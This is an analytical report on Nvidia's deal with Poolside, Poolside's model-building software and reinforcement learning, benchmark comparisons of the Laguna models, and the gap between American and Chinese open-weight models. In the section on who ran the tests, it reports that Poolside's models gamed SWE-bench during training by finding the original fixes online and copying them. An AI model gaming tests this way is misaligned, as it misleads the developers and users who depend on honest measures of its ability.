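No authority in the US, the EU or the UK is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into the Poolside deal as of early December 2026. The Justice Department may not need a new one, because its long-running investigation of Nvidia already covers the company's deals and its stakes in other firms, according to Stan. The lack of news is weak evidence that there is no inquiry. The Justice Department opened its Groq inquiry soon after that deal was announced, but the public didn't learn of it for more than eight months.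 With a similar delay, the public wouldn't learn of a Poolside inquiry until about May 2027.

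## What the Model Factory does and how good its models are

The $6 billion deal makes sense for Nvidia only if Poolside's software and engineers can help it build better models, or build them faster. Poolside's record is fairly good evidence that it can build models quickly. It released four between April and July 2026, and in Poolside's own tests the last of them roughly matched open models several times its size. It is less clear how much of this Nvidia could have done without Poolside, and whether methods that worked for models of 33 to 226 billion parameters will help with a trillion-parameter model.

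Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (May 2026) gives the fullest account of the software. The Model Factory's programs share one code base and one record of everything the researchers have tried.

### Launching and comparing experiments

Most work on a new model consists of small experiments. A researcher trains two small models that differ in one design choice, sees which scores better, and uses the better choice in the next large run. Much of the effort goes into finding free GPUs, copying the right settings and working out what a colleague ran last month.

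Poolside's researchers write every experiment as code in a shared repository. Each run has its own ID, and a program called Dagster records the data, settings and earlier results that each run depended on. Researchers can trace a single token of a finished model's training data back to the document it came from. Tests run automatically on partly trained models, so results are comparable without anyone organising the tests. AI agents also use the system to design and run experiments and to look for faults.

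Poolside wrote its own scheduler to assign jobs to GPUs. It places a job on a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs in less than a minute, while the open-source scheduler Poolside used before could take tens of minutes. Poolside's *The Model Factory* also reports that experiments that once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour. Most of that saving must come from people no longer setting up experiments by hand, since the scheduler alone saved only minutes.

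Research and customer products use the same code, so a researcher can put a successful idea into the next large model by changing a setting. Poolside gives the example of someone outside the post-training team who ran the first stages of post-training for one of the models without needing help. (Post-training is everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning.)

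The Model Factory lets researchers try more ideas in a week. It isn't a scientific discovery, and other large developers presumably have similar systems.

### Choosing the data

Poolside collected about 27 trillion unique tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and synthetic text, which another model has written or rephrased. For its first Laguna model, M.1, it filtered web pages strictly and chose the proportions by hand. This left too little good material for such a long training run, and training repeated the same documents too often. For the next model, XS.2, Poolside threw out only the quarter of web samples that were clearly noise and ranked the rest, so that training used the best pages heavily and the poor ones only occasionally.

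AutoMixer chooses the proportions. In each round it trains about 60 tiny models, each with about half a billion parameters, on different mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. It tests them on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and fits a formula that predicts how a mixture will affect each kind of score. It then looks for the mixture $x$ that gives the highest value of

$$\sum_j w_j f_j(x) - \lambda D_{KL}(x \,\|\, x_0)$$

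Here $f_j(x)$ is the predicted score on ability $j$, and $w_j$ is how much the researchers care about that ability. The second term penalizes moving away from $x_0$, the mixture they would have chosen by hand. $D_{KL}$ measures the distance between the two mixtures, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Without the penalty, AutoMixer might choose only one kind of data because of a quirk in the tiny models.

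In a trial, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored 39% higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 25% higher on a mathematics test than one trained on the handmade mixture. AutoMixer had not used either test to choose the mixture. Scores on common-sense questions fell by between 1% and 7%. The gains are large for the computing involved, since a round of 60 tiny models takes at most about 2% of the computation needed to pre-train XS.2. But the comparison is with Poolside's own earlier mixture, which the company now considers flawed, and Nvidia may already have a better one.

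### Training on thousands of GPUs

Titan is the software Poolside uses to train its models. It began as a copy of TorchTitan, an open-source library, and Poolside has since made more than 2,200 changes to it. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so Titan splits the parameters and the work across thousands of GPUs. It is designed to keep each GPU calculating while data moves between the others.

After each batch of text, the GPUs calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors. Poolside's optimiser, Muon, then uses the gradient to update the parameters. It processes a whole grid of parameters at once and evens out the update, so that a few strong patterns in the gradient don't outweigh the weaker ones. Titan spreads each grid over many GPUs, so Poolside gathers it on one GPU, does the calculation there and sends the pieces back while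 other work continues. For M.1, this added less than 1% to the time of each training step.

With thousands of GPUs, some will always be failing. Titan replaces a failed machine and restarts from the last saved copy, usually without waking an engineer. A chip that gives wrong answers without crashing is harder to catch, so Titan trains several identical copies of the model in parallel and regularly checks that they still match exactly. In one run, Poolside found a single machine whose faulty arithmetic was disturbing the whole model. It had also done less obvious damage in earlier runs.

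### One coding task from start to finish

Most of the improvement in Poolside's latest model came from reinforcement learning and the stage before it, in which the model imitates worked examples. Suppose a programmer fixed a calendar program that skipped 29 February and added tests for the fix. Poolside's software finds this change in a public repository and turns it into a task for the model. It restores the code as it was before the fix, writes a problem statement from the programmer's description and hides the tests. It keeps the task only if the real fix passes the tests and the unfixed code fails them. This and other filters reduced about 236,000 changes to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

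The model then attempts the task several times, each time in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the code. A program called a harness carries out the model's requests to read files, edit them or run commands, and returns the results. When the model stops, the software runs the hidden tests.

Apart from a few penalties, the reward depends only on whether an attempt passes the tests. An attempt that passes earns 1, and one that fails or runs out of time earns 0. The model loses 0.1 if it sends a malformed request to a tool or gives up after too few steps. If a tool returns an error, a 0.05 penalty applies only to the tokens of that step.

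The training software next compares each attempt with the others at the same task. For attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$ and a length of $w_i$ tokens written by the model, it calculates

$$b_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} w_j r_j}{\sum_{j \neq i} w_j}, \qquad A_i = r_i - b_i$$

The baseline $b_i$ is the average reward of the other attempts, with longer ones counting for more. The advantage $A_i$ is this attempt's reward minus that average. Say the model makes four attempts of equal length at the calendar bug and one passes. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1, because all the others scored 0. Each failure has an advantage of minus one third. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Poolside therefore drops tasks that the model always or never solves, and picks the harder remaining tasks more often.

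The last step is the update. Poolside uses an objective called CISPO, which MiniMax, a Chinese developer, published in 2025:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - c_{low},\, 1 + c_{high})\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts to make the loss $L$ as small as possible.
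- $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the token the model wrote at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.
- $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the current model gives to that token, and $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ is the probability from the slightly older version that made the attempt.
- $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two. If the old version gave the token a 10% chance and the current one gives it 20%, the ratio is 2.
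- "Clip" keeps the ratio within limits. Poolside sets $c_{low}$ to 1 and $c_{high}$ to 4, so the ratio can range from 0 to 5.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all these tokens.

Reducing the loss makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. This is crude, because a useless step in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that found the bug. It works because, over thousands of tasks, useful steps appear more often in successful attempts.

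The formula includes the older version because the system is asynchronous. Some attempts take far longer than others, and expensive GPUs would sit idle if training had to wait for the slowest. Poolside uses one group of GPUs for training and another, two to three times as large, for making attempts. The trainer sends out new parameters after every two updates, while attempts are still in progress, so an attempt may come from a model that is a few updates old. The ratio corrects for the difference. The limit of 5 stops any one token from having too much influence if the two versions differ a lot.

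### The Laguna models

Poolside announced two models, M.1 and the smaller XS.2, on 28 April 2026. It published the weights of XS.2 that day and those of M.1 on 18 June, according to *Poolside*, a page on LabIndex, a site that tracks AI developers. XS 2.1, an improved version of XS.2, came next, and S 2.1 followed on 21 July. All four models are mixtures of experts, so each token uses only a small part of the model.

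| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Pre-training data | GPUs for pre-training | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | 225.8 billion | 23.4 billion | More than 30 trillion tokens | 6,144 H200s | Apache 2.0 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 33.4 billion | 3 billion | More than 30 trillion tokens | 2,048 H200s | Apache 2.0 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 8 billion | Same data as XS 2.1 | 4,096 H200s | OpenMDW-1.1 |

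Both licences allow commercial use. *Laguna XS 2.1*, a page on Nvidia's model service, confirms that XS 2.1 is the same size as XS.2 and comes under OpenMDW.

XS.2 took five weeks from the start of training to release. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports that S 2.1 took 60 days. Neither figure includes the time spent collecting data or writing the software, and S 2.1 reused its predecessor's data without changes. Leaving out that work is a fair way to measure a factory, since its purpose is to avoid repeating it. But another company starting from nothing couldn't expect to finish in 60 days.

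The next table compares Poolside's models with others from about the same time. SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro test whether a model can fix problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks by typing commands. The numbers are the percentage of tasks solved. The April models were tested on version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench and the July models on version 2.1. A dash means Poolside lists no score.

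| Model | Total / used per token (billions) | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2026** | | | | |
| Laguna XS.2 | 33 / 3 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35 / 3 | 67.2 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 / 31 | 51.7 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Laguna M.1 | 226 / 23 | 63.1 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 / 13 | 73.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| **July 2026** | | | | |
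| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 / 8 | 78.5 | 59.4 | 70.2 |
| Tencent Hy3 | 295 / 21 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| Inkling | 975 / 41 | — | 54.3 | 63.8 |

The April models were respectable but not leaders, and they would not have justified a $6 billion deal on their own. XS.2 scored lower than a Chinese model of almost the same size on all three tests, trailing by nearly 16 points on Terminal-Bench. M.1 scored lower than a Chinese model that is somewhat larger but needs less computation because it uses far fewer parameters per token.

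S 2.1 is much better. It scores close to Hy3, which is two and a half times its size, and higher than Inkling, an American model from Thinking Machines Lab that is more than eight times its size. On Poolside's leaderboard, two models of nearly the same size as S 2.1, Mistral Small 4 and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Super, score 21.4% and 38.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both are general-purpose models, while Poolside concentrates on code, but S 2.1's lead is large enough to explain Nvidia's interest.

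Poolside's models also improved quickly. M.1 scores 44.9% on the same version of Terminal-Bench, according to AI Magazine's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the West’s most capable open-weight model*, which carries the company's announcement. Three months later, a model half its size scored 25 percentage points higher.

The headline claim about the West holds among the open models on Poolside's July Terminal-Bench list. The best closed models and the best Chinese open model were about 18 points ahead. The gap was wider on DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks, where S 2.1 solved 40.4% of the tasks and the leading models solved around 70%.

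### Who ran the tests

Poolside tested its own models itself. For other models, it used the highest scores it could find from their developers or public leaderboards. Poolside's model card, *Laguna S 2.1*, marks which of these scores came from third parties. Using the highest scores helps competitors, but other parts of the set-up favour Laguna.

The main one is time. Poolside allowed S 2.1 five hours for each Terminal-Bench task and six for each DeepSWE task, because it wanted to measure ability rather than speed. It also tripled the memory and storage limits on Terminal-Bench to stop tasks from crashing. Other developers may have set stricter limits. The extra time matters because S 2.1's reasoning is very long. Turning off its thinking mode cuts its DeepSWE score from 40.4% to 16.5% and the average length of an attempt from 249,000 tokens to 99,000.

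S 2.1's DeepSWE score also comes from Poolside's own harness, while the official leaderboard uses a different one. Poolside argues that this gave S 2.1 little advantage, since many models reportedly do as well or better in the official harness. But Poolside acknowledges that S 2.1 sometimes struggles with tools in other companies' harnesses, because it has memorized how the tools in Poolside's harness work. Customers who use a different harness may therefore get worse results than the table shows.

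Poolside was unusually open about its models' cheating on tests. The models had internet access during most tests, and at one point in training a checking program flagged more than half the attempts at SWE-bench tasks because the model had found the original fix online and copied it. Poolside added an instruction not to do this, and the share of flagged attempts fell below 2%. It then published every attempt behind its final scores, so anyone can read what the model did. Few developers do this, and it makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely.

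Independent results are scarce. In June, LabIndex noted that Artificial Analysis, a widely used testing company, did not track Poolside, and that all of LabIndex's own scores for Laguna came from Poolside. One outside test is SvelteBench, which checks whether models can write components for the Svelte web framework. XS.2, a small model, scored 95.6% and came 75th of 286 models. The test is too easy to reveal much about Laguna, since 39 models have a perfect score and GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model on Terminal-Bench, also got 95.6%. S 2.1's scores are probably about right for the conditions Poolside chose, but no published outside test confirms how it compares with its rivals under equal conditions.

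### Fewer than 70 people

On the Latent Space podcast's *Inside the Model Factory*, Kant said fewer than 70 people were building the model and cited this as evidence of efficiency. The technical report partly supports this claim, crediting just over 80 researchers and engineers with M.1, XS.2 and the software behind them. Eight of those people had left by late May. Nvidia's open-model team is several times larger, though it builds many more models.

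Poolside's small team is good evidence that the software saves work, but there are other possible reasons it needed so few people. Poolside worked on little except coding, and it could draw on other developers' published research. CISPO came from MiniMax, and Poolside's version of Muon came from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. An open-source model also wrote many of the worked examples that M.1 and XS.2 learned to imitate. The engineers may also be very good, in which case the job offers matter more than the licence.

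Pengming Wang, the co-head of applied research, said that S 2.1 had learned better habits, such as checking its work and not claiming success too early, but had not necessarily become more intelligent. Poolside credits most of the difference between S 2.1 and the XS models to post-training. Nvidia probably had the most to gain in post-training, since it was already looking for more practice tasks.

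### What Nvidia already had

Nvidia seems unlikely to have needed Titan, since it has sold or given away software for building models for years. Trillion Labs, a Korean developer, prepared its training data with Nvidia's NeMo Curator (NVIDIA, 2026). Poolside itself recommends Nvidia's NeMo AutoModel to customers who want to train S 2.1 further. One of the ways Titan splits a model across GPUs comes from Megatron-LM, a 2019 paper co-written by Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro. Nvidia had also trained a model more than twice the size of M.1 before the deal.

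Much of the rest is public. Poolside described its data pipelines, training, code execution and post-training in a series of articles, listed in *The hidden engineering behind foundation model building*, and then published the technical report. Asynchronous reinforcement learning is also common. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveys 16 open-source libraries for it and finds that the field has settled on the same basic design, which uses separate GPUs for training and for generating attempts. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, released a 106-billion-parameter model and all the software used to train it, so companies can get a free working system for a model of about S 2.1's size.

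A description of a method is still much less useful than code that already works on thousands of GPUs and the people who know where it breaks. But Nvidia has its own large clusters and code, and combining two such systems is slow work. Poolside's tools save so much effort at Poolside because they depend on one another, but that will also make it harder to separate one, such as AutoMixer, and connect it to Nvidia's software.

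The practice tasks would be easier to move, because their hidden tests work for any model. Poolside had 409,000 of them for S 2.1, including 168,000 in software engineering and 83,000 in terminal use. Nobody has said whether the licence covers the tasks, and $6 billion looks very expensive if it doesn't. Poolside's definition of the Model Factory includes its data, but the company bought some of the tasks from outside suppliers and may not have the right to pass those on.

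### How quickly the methods age

In August, a month after S 2.1 came out, Ornith AI announced an open model that scored 86.1% on the same Terminal-Bench and 56% on DeepSWE, according to Latent Space. The model is more than three times the size of S 2.1, so the two aren't directly comparable, but S 2.1's lead over larger models had already started to shrink. Latent Space reported in the same issue that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was using a newer method of asynchronous reinforcement learning in its GLM models.

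The tests change just as fast. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, complains in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) that most coding benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful. Its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published four months after S 2.1, compares models on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but doesn't include Laguna.

SWE-2.1 is also an example of a cheaper approach. Cognition did no pre-training and only applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K3. The model scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 24.1% for the previous version, which was built the same way. This suggests that good reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot, which is encouraging for Nvidia. It also suggests that a company can get this benefit without the data pipelines, AutoMixer or Titan. But Nvidia can't easily copy Cognition, because a model built on Kimi would hardly count as an American alternative to Chinese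 models.

The Model Factory should stay useful longer than any model it makes, because its owner can replace one part at a time. Poolside did this between M.1 and XS.2, when it changed the attention mechanism, the training schedule and the data. But without the engineers to keep finding replacements, the software Nvidia has licensed would be out of date within a year or two.

### From 118 billion parameters to a trillion

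Nemotron 4 is supposed to have about a trillion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest model Poolside has released. Poolside's experience shows that problems can appear with size. It added new special tokens with random starting values to both XS.2 and M.1, which is seven times larger. XS.2 trained normally, but in M.1 this destabilised training and left some of the experts unused. Poolside says XS.2 avoided M.1's other training problems because the team had learned from them. That is probably partly true, but a smaller model would have had fewer problems anyway.

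Some of the methods are also based on experiments with small models. Poolside has a formula for the learning rate, which controls how much the optimiser changes the model at each step. It fitted the formula to models that use at most 2.2 billion parameters per token and applied it to XS.2, which uses 3 billion. A trillion-parameter model might use 50 billion, so Nvidia would have to repeat the experiments or trust the formula far outside the range where anyone has checked it. AutoMixer has the same limitation, since the best mixture for a tiny model may not be the best for a huge one.

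The step from XS 2.1 to S 2.1 is more encouraging. Poolside kept the data, made the model three and a half times larger and changed the post-training, and the Terminal-Bench score rose from 33.4% to 70.2%. Other parts of the Factory should be more valuable in a larger run, because with more GPUs, failures are more frequent and an undetected fault wastes more computing time. The practice tasks will also work for a model of any size, although a stronger model will solve more of them on every attempt and learn nothing from those.

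In mid-July, Poolside started pre-training a larger Laguna model, which would have shown whether its recipe still worked at that size. It doesn't appear to have released the model by early December.

On this evidence, the deal is easier to justify as a way to put an experienced team to work quickly than as a purchase of technology. Nvidia could probably have built equivalent software itself, but that would have taken time, which may have been scarcer than money with the final training of Nemotron 4 about to begin. Whether the deal was worth $6 billion depends on how many months it saves, which neither company has disclosed.

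### A warning for customers

Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, thinks buyers of coding models should care less about scores than about who will build the next version, because "benchmarks age faster than a two-year platform bet". He argues that a company that standardises on a model depends on whoever runs the model's pipeline, and advises customers to ask who owns it before they sign.

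Poolside still owns the pipeline for Laguna but may have few people left to run it. A customer should ask who will train the next Laguna, and whether there will be one. If there isn't, the customer could pay another company to adapt S 2.1, because the weights are public.

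## Whether Nvidia can catch the Chinese open models

Chinese developers had the best open-weight models when news of the Poolside deal broke in August 2026, and they still had the best one in early December. By then, an open model from Amazon was about three months behind it. Nvidia's largest released model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, is far behind both. Its successor belongs to the Nemotron 4 family, which Nvidia plans to start releasing in early 2027.

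### The sceptics' case

The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's People's Daily, responded to the deal with an editorial that People's Daily Online republished as *Nvidia wants to 'copy China's homework' and we welcome it* (2026). The editorial argues that if Nvidia treats open source only as a way to win chip orders, its "American DeepSeek" may turn out to be "nothing more than an expensive shell".

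*Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026) quotes two Chinese analysts. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute called the deal a defensive move that Nvidia might lose interest in once competition eases. Chen pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep their best weights private. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, said Chinese companies had put "considerable pressure" on Nvidia, which needs everyone to keep expecting more chip purchases.

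A state-owned paper has an interest in presenting an American purchase as a Chinese victory. But Chen also conceded that China's lead will shrink as rich American companies borrow designs that Chinese developers have published.

Western observers give the sceptics better evidence. In *Open Language Models*, an October lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists ten key open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of Nvidia's Nemotron models is on the list, but DeepSeek V4 isn't either, so the omission isn't strong evidence against Nvidia.

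The Chinese developers also release models quickly. Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November. A model that Nvidia designed in August to rival K3 will have to compete with whatever follows K3.1 Pro.

Interconnects describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", so Nvidia may gain little from nearly matching the Chinese models. If most developers choose from the few best models, the fifth best could attract hardly any users, however much it cost to build.

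The Chinese lead is fairly recent, though, and American developers have led in open weights before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released V4 in the spring. The smaller version, V4-Flash, outscored Poolside's M.1. The larger version, V4-Pro, came out on 24 April 2026, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* An online tracker of 324 open models, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matches V4-Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model that had reached the same level 2.2 months earlier. That was the smallest gap the tracker had recorded.

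Moonshot, a Beijing startup, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about five times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the unveiling because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines, which was useful to Moonshot given its shortage.

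Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro on 23 October, at first only through its own service. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison notes that no open or soon-to-be-open model had previously scored so well against frontier models.

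By 4 December, K3.1 Pro had slipped to 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis appears to have changed the tests.

### How to measure the gap

The gap is hard to follow over time because the tests change. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, therefore uses Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka measures each major open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public.

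Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scores 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so open models' lag behind closed ones had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the measurement date matters. At release, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Ergo was 175 days behind, a wider difference than in the headline figures. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, so Moonshot has been gaining on the closed developers. Raschka can only count publicly available models, and the closed developers may have reached these scores earlier in private.

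Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. A Mozilla report also found a four-month gap for Chinese models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The gap may be much larger on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models to do well on a public test, deliberately or by accident. The post seems to date from the spring, before Kimi K3, so the gap may have narrowed since.

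Results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo in December suggest that the difference remains. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks and Fable 5.2 solved 75.2%. On Amazon's unpublished set of very long tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 13.1% and Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. The secrecy of Amazon's tasks probably doesn't fully explain this result, because K3.1 Pro also scored about half as high as Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, a new public test. Three months is a fair estimate for a broad average, but it is too low for long and unfamiliar work.

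Nvidia's task is easier than closing that gap because it is reportedly trying to match the best open models, not the best closed ones.

### Ergo and the other American models

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, the day Nvidia announced Nemotron 4. Few people expected it, because Amazon had shut its artificial general intelligence lab in July. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) calls Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, according to TrustList's *Ergo*.

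The table below comes from Amazon's comparison. The first two tests measure coding and the last two measure professional work. Briefcase-AA uses Elo ratings, as chess does, while the other scores are out of 100. Amazon ran the coding tests itself for the open models and took the professional work scores from independent leaderboards.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA | Briefcase-AA |
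|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1672 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 1615 |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu (China) | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 | 1498 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 | 1527 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1347 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 | 1281 |
| Beam | Reflection AI (US) | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 | 976 |
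| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 879 |
| Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic (US) | 75.2 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 1783 |

K3.1 Pro comes out ahead on eight of the nine public tests in the full comparison, even though Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good. Ergo beats it on all three of Amazon's internal tests, which use work from Amazon's businesses. The independent leaderboards also rank K3.1 Pro first and Ergo second among these open models, so that order is probably right.

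If Briefcase-AA uses the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer K3.1 Pro's work to Ergo's about 58% of the time and to Nemotron 3 Ultra's about 99% of the time.

Meta led in open-weight models during the Llama years and has returned as a middling competitor with its open release of Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open is well behind Ergo on every test in the table and almost fails Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Ergo's success weakens the claim that no American company can get near the Chinese models. But it also weakens the case for paying Poolside, because Amazon got this far without the Model Factory. Amazon has optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Nvidia hopes Nemotron will keep developers on its GPUs, and Amazon can use Ergo in the same way to draw them to its own chips.

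Nvidia may be able to compete on licensing. Ergo comes with a revenue-sharing licence and an acceptable-use policy, according to Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW-1.1, the same licence Poolside chose for its latest models, and published data and code as well as weights, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. Lambert says in his lecture that Nvidia publishes a good amount of its training data, but not all of it. A company that wants to build a product without owing Amazon part of its revenue might accept a somewhat weaker Nemotron, but probably not one as weak as Nemotron 3 Ultra.

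### Nemotron from 3 to 3.5

In June Nvidia arguably had the best American open model. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Nemotron 3 Ultra 47.7 on its Intelligence Index, well ahead of Google's Gemma 4 at 39.2 but behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 53.9. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia to test the model before its release, so the score is more independent than one from Nvidia itself, but not fully independent. The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token (Artificial Analysis, *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced*, 2026).

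Comparing these numbers with later ones is misleading. Artificial Analysis scored Nemotron 3 Super at 36 in March and at 26 in August, on a harder version of its index. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 24 when it came out in August and scores 6 on version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3.5 Lightningの知能、性能、料金の分析*.

| Model | Total parameters | Score, March to June | Score, August | Score, version 5.0.1 |
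|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | About 30 billion | 24 | 15 | — |
| Nemotron 3 Super | About 120 billion | 36 | 26 | — |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 47.7 | — | — |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 31.6 billion | — | 24 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | About 120 billion | 33.3 | 24 | — |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. The August column shows real progress, since Lightning is about as big as Nano but scores 9 points higher, almost as high as a model four times its size. But Lightning is a small model for simple tasks and is far behind the Chinese leaders. On version 5 of the index, Lambert puts K3.1 Pro in the low 40s, Ergo at about 38 and GLM 5.3 in the low 30s.

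On 15 October, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120-billion-parameter model that also handles images. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Nvidia trained it on about 26 trillion tokens and used reinforcement learning in 100 open environments. Nvidia says the model is comparable to its largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size, and nearly five times faster than others in its class. The first comparison is presumably with Nemotron 3 Ultra. If so, the reduction in size is impressive, but Ultra is no longer a high standard.

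Amazon's results may make Ultra look worse than it is. A score of exactly zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0 can mean either that a model can't do the tasks or that it works badly with the testing software. On GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, Ultra scored a respectable 78.7 to K3.1 Pro's 89.0. But Ultra scored only 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA, which Amazon didn't run. Ultra seems to do some office work competently but fail at long tasks that require using tools and recovering from mistakes.

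Poolside could help most here. Laguna S 2.1 solved 40.4% of DeepSWE tasks in Poolside's own tests, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is nearly five times the size, solved 3.7% in Amazon's. The two companies tested under different conditions, and Poolside gave its model ample time, but these differences are unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap.

### What Nvidia has announced for Nemotron 4

Nemotron 4 will come in three sizes, called Super, Ultra and Lightning, according to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*. Super comes first, in early 2027, and is for AI agents doing long coding and office jobs. Ultra is for harder work, and Lightning is for cheap routine tasks.

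Nvidia's claims for Super are still promises. In its summary, Nvidia writes that Super "delivers" the highest efficiency in its class and "frontier accuracy", as if the model were already available, but it later writes that the new architecture is "slated to" deliver that efficiency. 杨 makes clear that Nvidia's figure of five times faster is a maximum.

The speed claim is easier to believe than the accuracy claim. A model's speed depends mostly on its design, so Nvidia can measure it before training finishes. Accuracy depends on how well the training goes, and outsiders can check it only once they have the model. "Frontier accuracy" is also vague, since Nvidia doesn't say which frontier it means.

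The trillion-parameter model, presumably Nemotron 4 Ultra, appears to be later than its developers had hoped. People working on it said in August that it might be ready by late autumn at the earliest, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达研发万亿参数开源模型Nemotron 4，目标比肩全球顶尖开源模型*. 杨 reports that Ultra will follow Super but gives no date. In the previous generation, Ultra came out less than three months after Super, and a similar interval would put the new one in spring or early summer 2027.

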